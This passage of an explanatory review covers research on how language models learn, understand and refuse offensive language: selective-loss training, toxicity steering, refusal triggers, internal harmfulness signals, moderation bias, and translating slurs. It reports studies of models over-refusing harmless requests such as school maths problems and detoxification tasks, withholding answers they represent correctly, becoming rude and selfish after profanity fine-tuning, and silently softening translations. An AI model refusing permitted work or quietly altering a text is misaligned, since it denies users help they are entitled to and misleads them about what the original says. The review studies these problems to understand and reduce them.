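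Classifier mistakes matter more in the unlikelihood variant. If the classifier wrongly marks an ordinary word to which the model gives a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.30, about ten times the penalty for "Boches" in the example. The model then learns to avoid a word that fits the context.

### A test on toxic Reddit posts

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues took an almost fully trained copy of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Its makers had filtered its training text for toxicity, so the text contained little abuse. The researchers trained the model on a final 4 billion tokens, about 212 million of which came from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter.

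The classifier scored these documents sentence by sentence. Even though every document had failed the filter, sentences that the classifier rated as not toxic contained 97 million of the tokens. Another 81 million were in "possibly toxic" sentences and 34 million in "definitely toxic" ones. The researchers compared five models:

- a control, which saw no added Reddit text;
- a model that saw only the harmless Reddit sentences;
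- a model that trained normally on all the Reddit text;
- a masked model, which got no reward for predicting possibly or definitely toxic sentences;
- an unlikelihood model, which received a penalty for predicting definitely toxic sentences but trained normally on possibly toxic ones, because penalising those had slightly harmed its performance.

To measure generation, the researchers had each model continue 2,000 passages from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective. To measure understanding, they trained probes on the models' last-layer activations to separate toxic from harmless comments in CivilComments, a collection of labelled online comments. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one.

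The control model wrote the least toxic text and had the worst probe score. Normal training on the Reddit text improved the probe score, but that model wrote significantly more toxic text than any of the others. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve the probe score, which suggests the gain came from the toxic text and not just from seeing how people write on Reddit. Both SLUNG models had better probe scores than the normally trained model while writing less toxic text. They kept their advantage after the researchers trained all the models to follow instructions.

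Masking didn't completely stop the model from learning to write toxic text. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. Adding more improved the masked model's probe score but also made its output somewhat more toxic, although the increase was much smaller than with ordinary training. The test may also miss some toxic output, because the models always wrote the most probable next token. A slur with a probability of 0.2 would rarely appear that way, but it could easily appear in one of the 25 varied continuations that Welbl and colleagues collected for each opening.

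Unlikelihood training made the model less likely to produce offensive text, but also worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. On harmless Reddit text that the models had not seen, the unlikelihood model had a perplexity of 17.91, compared with 17.14 for the masked model and 17.41 for the normally trained one. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The models hardly differed on the more general text that OLMo had originally learned from.

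Scoring whole sentences probably caused some of this damage. When a sentence is definitely toxic, the unlikelihood variant penalises every word in it, including "the" and "and". Scoring whole sentences also weakens the learning that selective loss is supposed to preserve. If the two sentences about the Boches and the German guns were combined, the classifier could mark "German" as high-risk along with "Boches", and the model would get no reward for connecting them.

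A sentence-level classifier may also mark a quotation as toxic. The great-grandchild's post about the letters is a single sentence, so if the slur pushes its score above the threshold, the whole post is marked. A masked model is then not trained to write about slurs in this way, and an unlikelihood model is trained to avoid it. SLUNG works with any classifier, so a developer could mark only the slur, or only slurs that someone is using rather than mentioning. The second option would require a classifier that can already tell use from mention.

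### Authors the model does not name

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues marked exactly the words they wanted the model to avoid. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers in TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about invented authors, with the authors' names marked as high-risk. They asked the models the questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the replies. To count as partly correct, a reply had to contain some true information that wasn't in the question.

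| Model | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B before fine-tuning | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary training | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked loss | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood loss | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The original model often gave names because it copied them from the questions. After masked training, it nearly stopped giving names, although the training never penalized it for writing them. When asked what an author called Roshni Rahman is best known for, the masked model replied, "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit." Similarly, an explanation can avoid repeating "Boche" by calling it "the soldier's word for the Germans."

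This is better evidence of understanding than a probe score, because the models had to produce facts. But selective loss also reduced the number of fully correct replies, by about a fifth with the unlikelihood loss and a quarter with the masked loss. The grading is a little uncertain, since the researchers compared GPT-4o's judgements with their own on only 15 replies. Learning facts about a person, such as what Roshni Rahman writes, is also simpler than learning a slur such as "Boche", which requires learning what attitude the word conveys.

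The models avoided names even when the user had just supplied them, so they had learned not to write the names at all. A model that treated slurs the same way could explain why Malfoy hurt Hermione by calling her a "mudblood", but it could not quote his remark or tell a reader which word French soldiers used for Germans in 1915. Selective loss applies to every occurrence the classifier marks, whether the writer was using the word or mentioning it. For a model to still be able to mention slurs, a developer would have to leave some mentions unmarked or teach the skill again later.

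### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict toxic text instead of filtering it out of the training data, then suppressed toxic output afterwards. They expected a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity to be easier to steer away from it.

They started from the idea that a model represents features of text, such as toxicity, as directions in the space of its activations. A model has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may lie close to the direction for something unrelated, and pushing the model away from one will disturb the other. Li and colleagues measured the entanglement of a feature i by its closest overlap with any other feature:

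E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1. The measure is 0 if the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. The researchers tested the idea on a tiny network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, where some overlap was unavoidable. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and its entanglement fell as they added more examples of it.

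They then trained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4, adding enough 4chan text to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that no model would be worse for having less of it. They did not measure entanglement in these larger models, but trained probes on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan text were more accurate by about one percentage point on average, and more of its attention heads, small components that combine information from different tokens, had unusually high accuracy. The average gain is small, but it is unlikely to come only from recognising bad words, because many ToxiGen statements are hateful without using slurs.

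Before steering, models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output. The researchers then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity as they wrote. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then began to rise again, though it stayed below that of the model trained only on clean text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, along with the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how much the steering damaged the model.

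| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

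Weak steering worked much better on the model trained on 4chan data, and it did almost no harm to that model's ordinary writing. The advantage of stronger steering is less clear. Medium steering of the 4chan model harmed ordinary writing about as much as strong steering of the clean model. It produced much less toxic text on ToxiGen, but slightly more on RealToxicityPrompts. The lowest toxicity scores in the table came with by far the highest loss.

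As with steering, 4chan text helped when Li and colleagues trained the models to prefer better replies over worse ones. After this training, the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts was 29.67 for the clean model and 13.02 for the model with 10% 4chan text. The 4chan text helped much less when they trained the models only to imitate good replies, with scores of 28.00 and 25.78.

Unlike selective loss, this approach teaches the model to write abuse and relies on steering to suppress it. Anyone with the model's weights can leave the steering off and get a more toxic model than filtering would have produced. The experiments also don't show whether a steered model could still quote or translate a slur. A model that avoids everything resembling toxicity would score very well on these tests but might be useless to the soldier's translator.

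### When the hidden words carry the knowledge

Selective loss can also prevent understanding. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used it to stop models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked medical tokens in the training text. For some models, these tokens stayed visible but did not count toward the loss, as in masked SLUNG. For others, a placeholder replaced them.

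The method worked as intended. The largest models with filtered tokens scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse outside medicine and biology. On common health questions, their answers were about ten times less likely to be correct than those of an unfiltered model, and one filtered model answered that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

Masking probably had such different effects because the researchers marked different amounts of text. Rathi and Radford wanted their classifier to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter". Once a classifier has marked most of a document's medical content, a model can learn little about medicine from the rest. A slur is easier to separate from its explanation, which can use ordinary words such as "German", "enemy" and "contempt". But if a developer marks whole abusive passages,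 masking becomes more like filtering.

Masking words still doesn't have quite the same effect as removing them. When Rathi and Radford tried to restore the largest models' medical knowledge by fine-tuning, the models trained with placeholders needed about four times as much medical text as the masked models. The masked models seem to have learned something useful from reading the words, even without being trained to predict them.

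Although the filtered models answered medical questions badly, probes could tell medical from non-medical tokens in them almost as well as in unfiltered models, and the difference was smaller in larger models. But the probes struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to separate the kind of text they had trained on from the kind they hadn't, which doesn't require knowing any medicine.

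This is a reason to be cautious about SLUNG's probe scores. Toxicity may be harder to detect through such a shortcut because toxic text, as Rathi and Radford note, is largely made of words that also appear in harmless text. But SLUNG itself treats toxic sentences differently in training. The unlikelihood loss even rewards a model for detecting toxic passages, since it must lower the probability of the words that would normally come next in them. The activations might therefore reveal what the classifier would have marked but little else about the text. This could also be why the SLUNG models score better on the probe than ordinarily trained models.

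This test measures only the simplest grade of comprehension, recognising that something is offensive. Researchers could test the other grades by asking the SLUNG models to explain unfamiliar slurs, much as Wang and colleagues asked about the invented authors.

*DETER* (2026) tested a stronger method, closer to the unlikelihood loss, by training models against medical text. This also made medical knowledge harder to restore in a small model, and it worked better combined with filtering. But the paper warns that a classifier's mistakes then affect what a model is trained against as well as what it learns from. It also suggests that a larger model might have enough capacity to keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression. That would defeat the purpose in medicine, but a developer would want a model to keep its knowledge of slurs while learning not to produce them.

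Masking has also worked in a much larger model, though only for an artificial token. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) inserted a made-up marker into the training text of a model with 120 billion parameters. The model could read the marker but was not trained to predict it. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, this model behaved much more safely than an otherwise identical one that had learned to predict the marker. The reason masking made such a difference is not known. The result shows that a large model can use a token it has never practised writing. However, an inserted marker is far easier to identify than a slur, which may be misspelled, quoted or new.

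Evidence also comes from models that have finished training. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed a tiny fraction of such models' weights. The models then wrote far fewer harmful replies but could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks.

### Teaching a model to swear

Ordinary training on offensive text may also change more than a model's vocabulary. In 2025 a forum user called megasilverfist tested this with profanity and described the results in *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers first saw it in models trained to write insecure code.

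The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. Megasilverfist collected factual answers about topics from Wikipedia and had an AI model rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then checked the rewrites and rejected any that had become hostile, derogatory or speculative. Megasilverfist fine-tuned Llama on the roughly 2,000 that remained.

Besides swearing, the resulting model was ruder, less coherent and more selfish. When a user said they were bored, it replied with an insult and a demand to be more specific. One reply to the offer of a wish was a request to discuss the television series *Breaking Bad* instead of whatever users wanted to talk about. Another was a request that the user track down a woman who had left the model. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often answered with left-wing policies such as a global minimum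 wage, which are unusual for a commercial model but hardly malicious.

Automatic grading made the change look worse than it was. The grading model gave low marks to harmless answers that contained swearing, even after megasilverfist told it to judge only the content. When megasilverfist read the 75 lowest-rated answers, only a minority seemed clearly malicious. However, a comparison model trained without the swearing had produced no clearly malicious answers. A grader with this bias could also mislead researchers checking whether a model has quoted a swear word harmlessly.

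OpenAI found that fine-tuning a model on incorrect answers in a narrow subject caused emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not. The profane answers were meant to be correct, so the swearing itself seems to have caused the change. Megasilverfist thinks the model took on the character of somebody who swears a lot, including that person's manners and opinions. A simpler explanation is that each swear word the model writes makes a rude continuation more likely. Megasilverfist planned to test this by having the original model continue the fine-tuned model's answers from the first swear word.

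This was an informal experiment on one small model, and the person who ran it did most of the grading. It taught the model to swear in its own replies, which is different from reading a soldier's letter or explaining what "damn" means. If the model adopted a character, answers that only mention swear words might not have the same effect, because all kinds of people explain words. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on answers that swear and another on answers that quote and explain the same words.

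## What refusal training does to comprehension

After refusal training, a model may decline to explain the soldier's letter, or may mark the great-grandchild's post as abuse. A user may conclude that the training damaged the model's understanding. That complaint can mean at least three things, each of which would need a different fix.

### Loss, withholding and bias

The loss claim is that refusal training removes the model's knowledge of offensive language. The withholding claim is that the knowledge remains, but the model refuses to output it. The bias claim is that the model can still identify what an offensive word means and whom it targets, but now classifies any text containing the word as harmful.

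A single refusal fits all three claims, so researchers need several tests, ideally on the same model before and after refusal training.

| Test after refusal training | If the model has lost knowledge | If it is withholding knowledge | If its verdicts are biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining "Boche" | Worse explanations | Refusals, but good explanations when it gives any | Good explanations |
| A probe that separates abusive from harmless posts containing "Boche" | Less accurate than before | About as accurate as before | About as accurate as before |
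| Verdicts on those posts | More mistakes of both kinds | Refusals in place of verdicts | More harmless posts flagged |

Suppose a model reads 200 posts that contain "Boche", half of them abusive. Before refusal training, it flags 80 of the abusive posts and 20 of the harmless ones. If it later flags 65 and 35, it has become worse at telling the two kinds apart, which suggests loss. If it instead flags 95 and 48, it may still rank the posts by abusiveness as well as before but flag them at a lower threshold, which suggests bias.

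This comparison works only if every post contains the slur. A biased model might rate the great-grandchild's post as worse than "Germans are barbarians", which contains no slur. If a test mixed the two kinds of post, this bias would make the model rank them less accurately, which could be mistaken for a loss of comprehension.

### How a model learns what to refuse

In refusal training, a model sees harmful requests followed by refusals and, usually, harmless requests followed by helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training tries to make small as

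L = α Σ loss(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) Σ loss(answer | harmless request)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get. The formula doesn't identify which part of a request makes it harmful. One example in the paper is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The deception is the reason to refuse, but "can you help me" and "create a video" also come before the refusal, so the model can learn to refuse after those phrases too. Xue and colleagues call such harmless cues refusal triggers.

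To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless parts. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for legal ways to get documents out of one. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it. They then had GPT-4o reword these requests in three steps, each producing a version less like the original. The table shows the refusal rates on these requests for a version of Llama 3 that had rarely refused anything.

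| Harmless request | Before refusal training | After training on refusals alone (α = 1) | After mixed training (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful request | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Reworded, with the same content | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| Reworded, with up to one detail dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Reworded freely | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The results for α = 1 are weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals might refuse anything. After the mixed training, which is more informative, the model refused more often the closer a request was to one it had learned to refuse. Llama 2 showed the same pattern after a slightly different form of training, with refusals falling from 66.94% to 31.73% across the four rows. But Llama 2 had already refused the closest requests more often before the training, at 22.18% against 3.21%, so the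 new examples don't explain the whole decline.

Xue and colleagues also compared Llama 2's activations on ordinary user requests with its activations on the triggers. The two were more similar for requests the model refused than for requests it answered. This is only a correlation, but the training experiments give some reason to think the similarity matters.

The choice of harmless training examples greatly affected how often the model refused harmless requests. When the researchers trained the Llama 3 model with about 22,000 general-purpose harmless requests, it refused 95.75% of a set of school maths problems, having refused none before. With just 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, it refused 0.99%. The second model was somewhat less reliable at refusing harmful requests, failing to refuse 7.95% of one test set, compared with 1.36% for the first. Commercial models normally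 refuse far less often than the first model did, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". But school maths problems contain nothing offensive, so a model can learn to refuse without having found anything harmful in the request.

Xue and colleagues did not test slurs, which would be a slightly different kind of cue. Their triggers are the wording left after GPT-4o removed the harmful parts, and it would probably have removed a slur too. But a slur in a hostile training request also comes before the refusal, so training should link it to refusing at least as strongly as it links "can you help me". The researchers mention words such as "inject" and "drop", which can look dangerous in one request and be ordinary database commands in another, and "Boche" is similarly ambiguous.

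Models asked to do legitimate work behave as this account would predict. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to remove the hate from hateful text, and the models refused the more toxic inputs disproportionately often. Cue learning can explain these refusals even if the models lost no knowledge, but showing that the knowledge survived requires evidence from inside them.

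### What stays inside the model

Lee and colleagues found in 2024 that training meant to make models less toxic, such as training on preferences between replies, doesn't remove the mechanism that produces toxic text. The model merely learns to bypass it. Li and colleagues cite this finding as one of their reasons for adding 4chan text to pre-training. They thought that if later training was unlikely to erase what a model knew about toxicity, it might be better to strengthen that knowledge from the start. However, keeping the mechanism doesn't prove that a model understands offensive language, since it could still be able to insult someone with "Boche" but explain the word badly.

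In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded models' activations at two points: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, which includes formatting that software adds after the request. At the first point, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A harmless request that the model would go on to refuse was closer to other harmless requests than to harmful ones. At the second point, the activations grouped by whether the model would refuse, and the same request was closer to those it would refuse than to those it would accept. In these cases the model seems to have represented the request correctly and refused it anyway, as the withholding claim predicts.

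Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different functions. After a harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Normally the model answered "No". Shifting its activations in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No".

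The first result is more convincing. Models say "Certainly" when they agree to help, so a general push towards refusing could not have produced that answer. But a model pushed towards refusing might say "No" however it judged the request, so the second result doesn't show very clearly that the model's judgement stayed the same.

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's harmfulness signal hardly changed when further training reversed its refusal behaviour. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation between the harmfulness signal and refusal in five model families.

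None of this work was specifically about slurs, but researchers could repeat it with requests that mention "Boche". If the word moved harmless requests into the harmful group at the first point, the bias claim would hold for those requests. If it changed only the activations at the second point, the model would be refusing requests it had correctly classified as harmless.

False refusals may also vary from task to task. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), Maskey, Dras and Naseem found that one direction in a model's activations could capture refusals of harmful requests across tasks, while the direction for refusals of harmless requests varied by task. Starting in the early layers, probes could distinguish the two types of refusal. So a model that refuses to translate the soldier's letter may be in a different internal state from one that refuses to write abuse. This is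 evidence against the simplest version of the bias claim, that the model just mistakes the translator for an abuser.

Offensive words can also be active inside a model that is writing something harmless. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used the logit lens in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. A language model normally turns the activations of its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this step to an earlier layer to see which token the activations there most resemble. While Llama-3.1-70B was writing a Dutch sentence about someone who enjoys shopping and chatting with friends, the lens showed sexual words that never appeared in the sentence.

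For this model, the rate of explicit words in the intermediate layers was 18.35% in Dutch, 11.25% in French, 8.13% in German, 7.19% in Mandarin and 6.25% in English. Meta had safety-tuned the model in English, French and German but not in Dutch, and Schut and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary may depend on the language and the model. Safety tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Meta hadn't tuned the model in Mandarin either, and the rate was lower there than in French or German. Google's Gemma-2-27B stayed below 0.4% in every language.

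The study compares languages, not stages of training, so it can't show what safety tuning added or removed. It does show that offensive words can be present in a model's internal activity even when its output is clean. The logit lens doesn't test whether the model understands those words.

### Refusing more without knowing less

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, followed both refusal and knowledge through the later stages of training. Their subject was public opinion in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They asked 26 models questions from large surveys and compared the replies with those of the people who had taken part. A model's accuracy on a question was

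1 − |model's answer − national average| ÷ length of the answer scale

For example, on a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers 3.1 where the national average is 2.2 scores 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.7.

Twenty-nine of the questions covered topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people. The researchers tested OLMo-32B, an open model, on these questions at several stages of its training.

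| Stage of training | Sensitive questions refused | Accuracy of the answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled while accuracy rose slightly and then held steady. These results alone don't rule out a loss of knowledge, because the accuracy figures cover only the questions the model answered. If the model increasingly refused the questions it knew least about, its average accuracy could stay steady even as its knowledge declined.

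When a model began to refuse a survey question, Zahraei and colleagues read off the probabilities it gave to the possible answers and ignored all other tokens. Across the models, the answers recovered this way had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers the models gave freely. Refusal had apparently hidden answers at least as good as the ones the models gave. The models were also most accurate about Palestine, the country they refused questions about most often.

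The difference between 0.718 and 0.690 is small, and the researchers found no gap in average accuracy when they widened the set to 222 sensitive questions. The method is also unreliable for any single question, since relabelling the possible answers can change the result. The researchers classed 11 of the 29 questions as cases of withholding, but on 9 others the models answered readily and were wrong.

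Predicting Algerians' views on domestic violence is a different skill from knowing what a slur means. The closest parallel for offensive language comes from the Bangla study, where gpt-oss-120b refused to rate the severity of most expressions but correctly explained most of those the researchers asked it to define.

### When a refusal counts as a verdict

Studies of how finished models moderate content often have only the models' replies as evidence, which makes it easy to confuse withholding with bias. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, 500 examples from a collection of hateful and harmless memes. The model had to describe the picture, state what the text meant, explain how the two worked together and then classify the meme. It produced usable results for 487 memes, but 144 of these were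 refusals, such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that."

To find the cause, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the pictures from those 144 memes again without the text, and asked the model only to analyse the image. It refused 72 and described the other 72. They concluded that the text had triggered the original refusals for the second group, typically because it contained slurs or words associated with serious harm. They argue that separate picture and text filters that ignore context act before the model can reason about the whole meme. One meme that the model refused had a caption about the "evolution" of Indians since independence in 1947, and is labelled not hateful in the collection.

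The researchers never sent the text alone, so the experiment doesn't establish that text alone caused half of the refusals. The combination of words and picture might have caused some of them, which is especially likely here because the collection's designers included memes that are hateful only when the two are combined. The second request also left out the question about hate, which could have made the model more willing to reply. And a user can't tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter.

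Selvanayagam and Kurti report that GPT-4o mini flags memes too readily and wrongly called 104 harmless ones hateful. But they scored every refusal as "hateful". They say the count that includes these 104 leaves refusals out, yet it adds up to 487 memes, and the model classified only 343. If the count does include refusals, then 144 of the 217 memes it lists as flagged were refusals, and the model called only 73 memes hateful. At least 31 of the 104 supposed mistakes would then be memes the model declined to judge, and much of its apparent bias would be refusal.

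Developers should distinguish between a model's refusal to judge a post and a confident wrong verdict, because a moderation system could send refused posts to a person for review, whereas a confident wrong verdict gives no sign that anyone should check it. A website's users might not care about the difference if their posts are removed either way.

Studies that separate hatefulness from offensive vocabulary provide better evidence of bias. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues found that models consistently did worse on hate without profanity and on profanity without hate. A model that had only become more cautious would flag more harmless swearing, but it would also catch more politely worded hate. Missing polite hate while flagging harmless swearing suggests that the models were relying on swear words to identify hate. *Please note that I’m just an AI*, which covered sixteen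 widely used models in 2024, also describes an over-reliance on profanity.

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) disputes how much this explains, arguing that researchers had not properly tested the idea in content moderation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, rated the comment "Yes you are." as toxic when it appeared without context, so a model can evidently be oversensitive even when a comment contains no offensive words.

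Even a clear bias against offensive words may not come from refusal training. Toxicity classifiers are biased against the word "gay", though nobody trained them to refuse. A language model could pick up a similar bias from its pre-training data, where slurs often appear in abusive posts.

### Comparing the same model before and after

The direct test would give the same posts to one model before and after refusal training. The nearest published comparison on hate speech uses different models. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones that had minimal safety training. The safety-trained models classified 69.0% of the texts correctly and the uncensored ones 64.1%. The study's 2025 preprint reported a much larger gap, 78.7% to 64.1%. Both kinds of model had trouble with irony, so refusal training is unlikely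 to be the main cause of that weakness.

The uncensored models did not do better than the safety-trained ones, which is a reason to doubt that safety training badly damages comprehension. The result can't show that there is no damage, because the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their scores. Selvaganapathy and Nasim say that their results describe models as companies deploy them, not the effect of safety training in isolation.

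Researchers have compared other abilities before and after training. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) reports that four Llama and Gemma models wrote less toxic text after instruction training, but this measures containment. In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) trained models on instructions with and without refusals among the examples. Those trained with refusals scored 4% to 33% lower on tests of reasoning, general knowledge and programming. This is the best evidence that refusals in training can do wider harm. None of the tests was about offensive language, though, and a low score doesn't show whether a model has lost an ability or stopped using it.

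A model fresh from pre-training often doesn't follow instructions, so in a test of comprehension it might fail to moderate a post simply because it continued writing the post. Researchers could avoid this by comparing the probabilities of "abuse" and "acceptable" as the next token at every stage of training. They would also need a second copy of the model, trained on the same instructions without the refusals, to separate the effect of refusal from that of instruction training in general. Instruction training may well improve comprehension, since the probe scores of the SLUNG models rose after it. The open models that Zahraei and colleagues used already come with several saved stages, so researchers could run much of this experiment without training new models.

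So far, there is little evidence that refusal training makes models lose their knowledge of offensive language. The studies of model internals suggest that a model's ability to recognise harm largely persists when its refusal behaviour changes, but this is the simplest form of comprehension. None of the studies above tests whether a model becomes worse at naming a slur's target, ranking its severity or recounting its history. This more detailed knowledge could fade without changing the results of a toxicity probe, particularly for slurs that were rare in pre-training.

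The claim that models withhold what they understand has the most support. Models refuse harmless requests that they represent internally as harmless, and they refuse survey questions even while assigning high probability to good answers. For slurs, the evidence is still indirect. It lacks a comparison of what a model would have said about a slur instead of refusing with what it said about the same slur before refusal training.

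It is fairly clear that many models are biased towards relying too heavily on offensive words when they judge a text. Whether refusal training causes this bias, worsens it or has no effect is unknown, because none of these studies compared the same model's verdicts on harmless mentions of a slur before and after that training. With that comparison, developers would know which stage of training to change. If the bias is already there after pre-training, changing the refusal examples may do little to improve how the model judges the great-grandchild's post, and the model will need examples that teach it to tell a mention from a use.

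## Translating and rewriting offensive text

A model can explain the slur "Boche" without repeating it and can moderate a post by outputting a harmless one-word label, but a translation that leaves out the offensive words changes what the speaker said. A paraphrase should also keep the tone of the original unless the user wants a different one. When translating or paraphrasing, a model can fail by refusing or by softening the text without mentioning the change.

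### Speaking for someone else

A translator who writes "The Boches shelled the village" in a translation of the soldier's letter isn't telling anyone that the Germans shelled a village, and may even doubt that they did. The sentence looks like a use of the slur because the word refers to German troops and has no quotation marks around it. But Mossop's *What Is a Translating Translator Doing?* defines translating as a kind of quoting, in which the translator works through a text piece by piece and imitates its wording. Mossop defines quoting as showing somebody selected features of the original. An English word can therefore quote a soldier who wrote only French, because it shows readers what he meant and how strongly he put it, though not the sound or spelling of his words.

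*A Socially Neutral Definition of Translating* treats quoting as a model of what every translator does, though it accepts that most translations don't look like quotations. The way interpreters use "I" supports this model. When a court interpreter says "I hit him first", nobody thinks the interpreter is confessing. The "I" refers to the witness, and any insult that follows is also the witness's.

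On this view, the soldier uses the slur and the translator only mentions it. But the translator is still responsible for choosing the English word. A translator who translates "Allemands" as "Boches" adds contempt of their own, and one who translates "Boches" as "Germans" misquotes the soldier by making him sound milder than he was.

Indiana courts require court interpreters to preserve a speaker's style and to interpret every statement, even an obscene one. Nevada Courts' *COPC Commentary 2025* says that an interpretation should keep the tone and register of the original "without additions or omissions".

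Interpreters don't always keep to the speaker's "I". Bot, in *Dialogue interpreting as a specific case of reported speech*, studied six videotaped psychotherapy sessions in which interpreters sometimes added "he says" or changed the pronoun. Doing this to disown an offensive word can have the opposite effect, because people who report a slur in indirect speech are normally using it themselves. An interpreter who says "I hate the Boches" when speaking for a soldier leaves the slur with him, while one who says "He says that he hates the Boches" is using it.

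### Five translations of one swear word

Suppose the letter also contains the sentence "Cette foutue pluie n'arrête pas", a complaint about rain that won't stop. "Foutue" is a fairly mild swear word, close to "damn" here. A translator could handle it in at least five ways.

| Choice | Translation | What it loses | Would a reader without French notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | This damn rain won't stop. | The associations of the French word, and perhaps a little of its force | No, but little has changed |
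| Softened | This wretched rain won't stop. | The swearing, though not the annoyance | No |
| Masked | This d\*\*n rain won't stop. | The soldier's openness about swearing | Yes, but not who added the asterisks |
| Described | This [mild swear word] rain won't stop. | The soldier's voice | Yes |
| Omitted | This rain won't stop. | The swearing and most of the annoyance | No |

Even "damn" is an imperfect equivalent of "foutue", because "foutue" comes from an old verb for having sex and "damn" comes from religion. The masked version lets the reader recover the word, but it might make an English reader think that the soldier was too polite to write it out, or that an army censor had masked it.

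A translator can soften a slur by choosing its neutral counterpart, or omit the group, as in "They shelled the village". Both versions read naturally, which is a problem for anyone who depends on the translation, because they may not notice that the slur is gone. Describing the offensive language instead works well for a scholar who wants to know how often soldiers swore, but badly for a novelist who wants to know how a soldier spoke.

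### Unrequested softening

*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) describes five ways translators handle unusual features of social media posts, such as misspellings, emojis and swearing. A translator can normalise the feature by replacing it with standard language, copy it unchanged, transfer it to an equivalent in the other language, omit it, or censor it by choosing something less offensive. For example, translating a swear word as "damn" in "this damn rain" transfers it, while "this wretched rain" censors it.

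The researchers compared the guidance given to human translators for four collections of posts. In all four, translators carried open profanity over into the other language. None omitted or censored it, but the researchers included omission and censorship in the comparison because they expected machines to do both. In three of the collections, translators also wrote out swear words that the original writers had masked.

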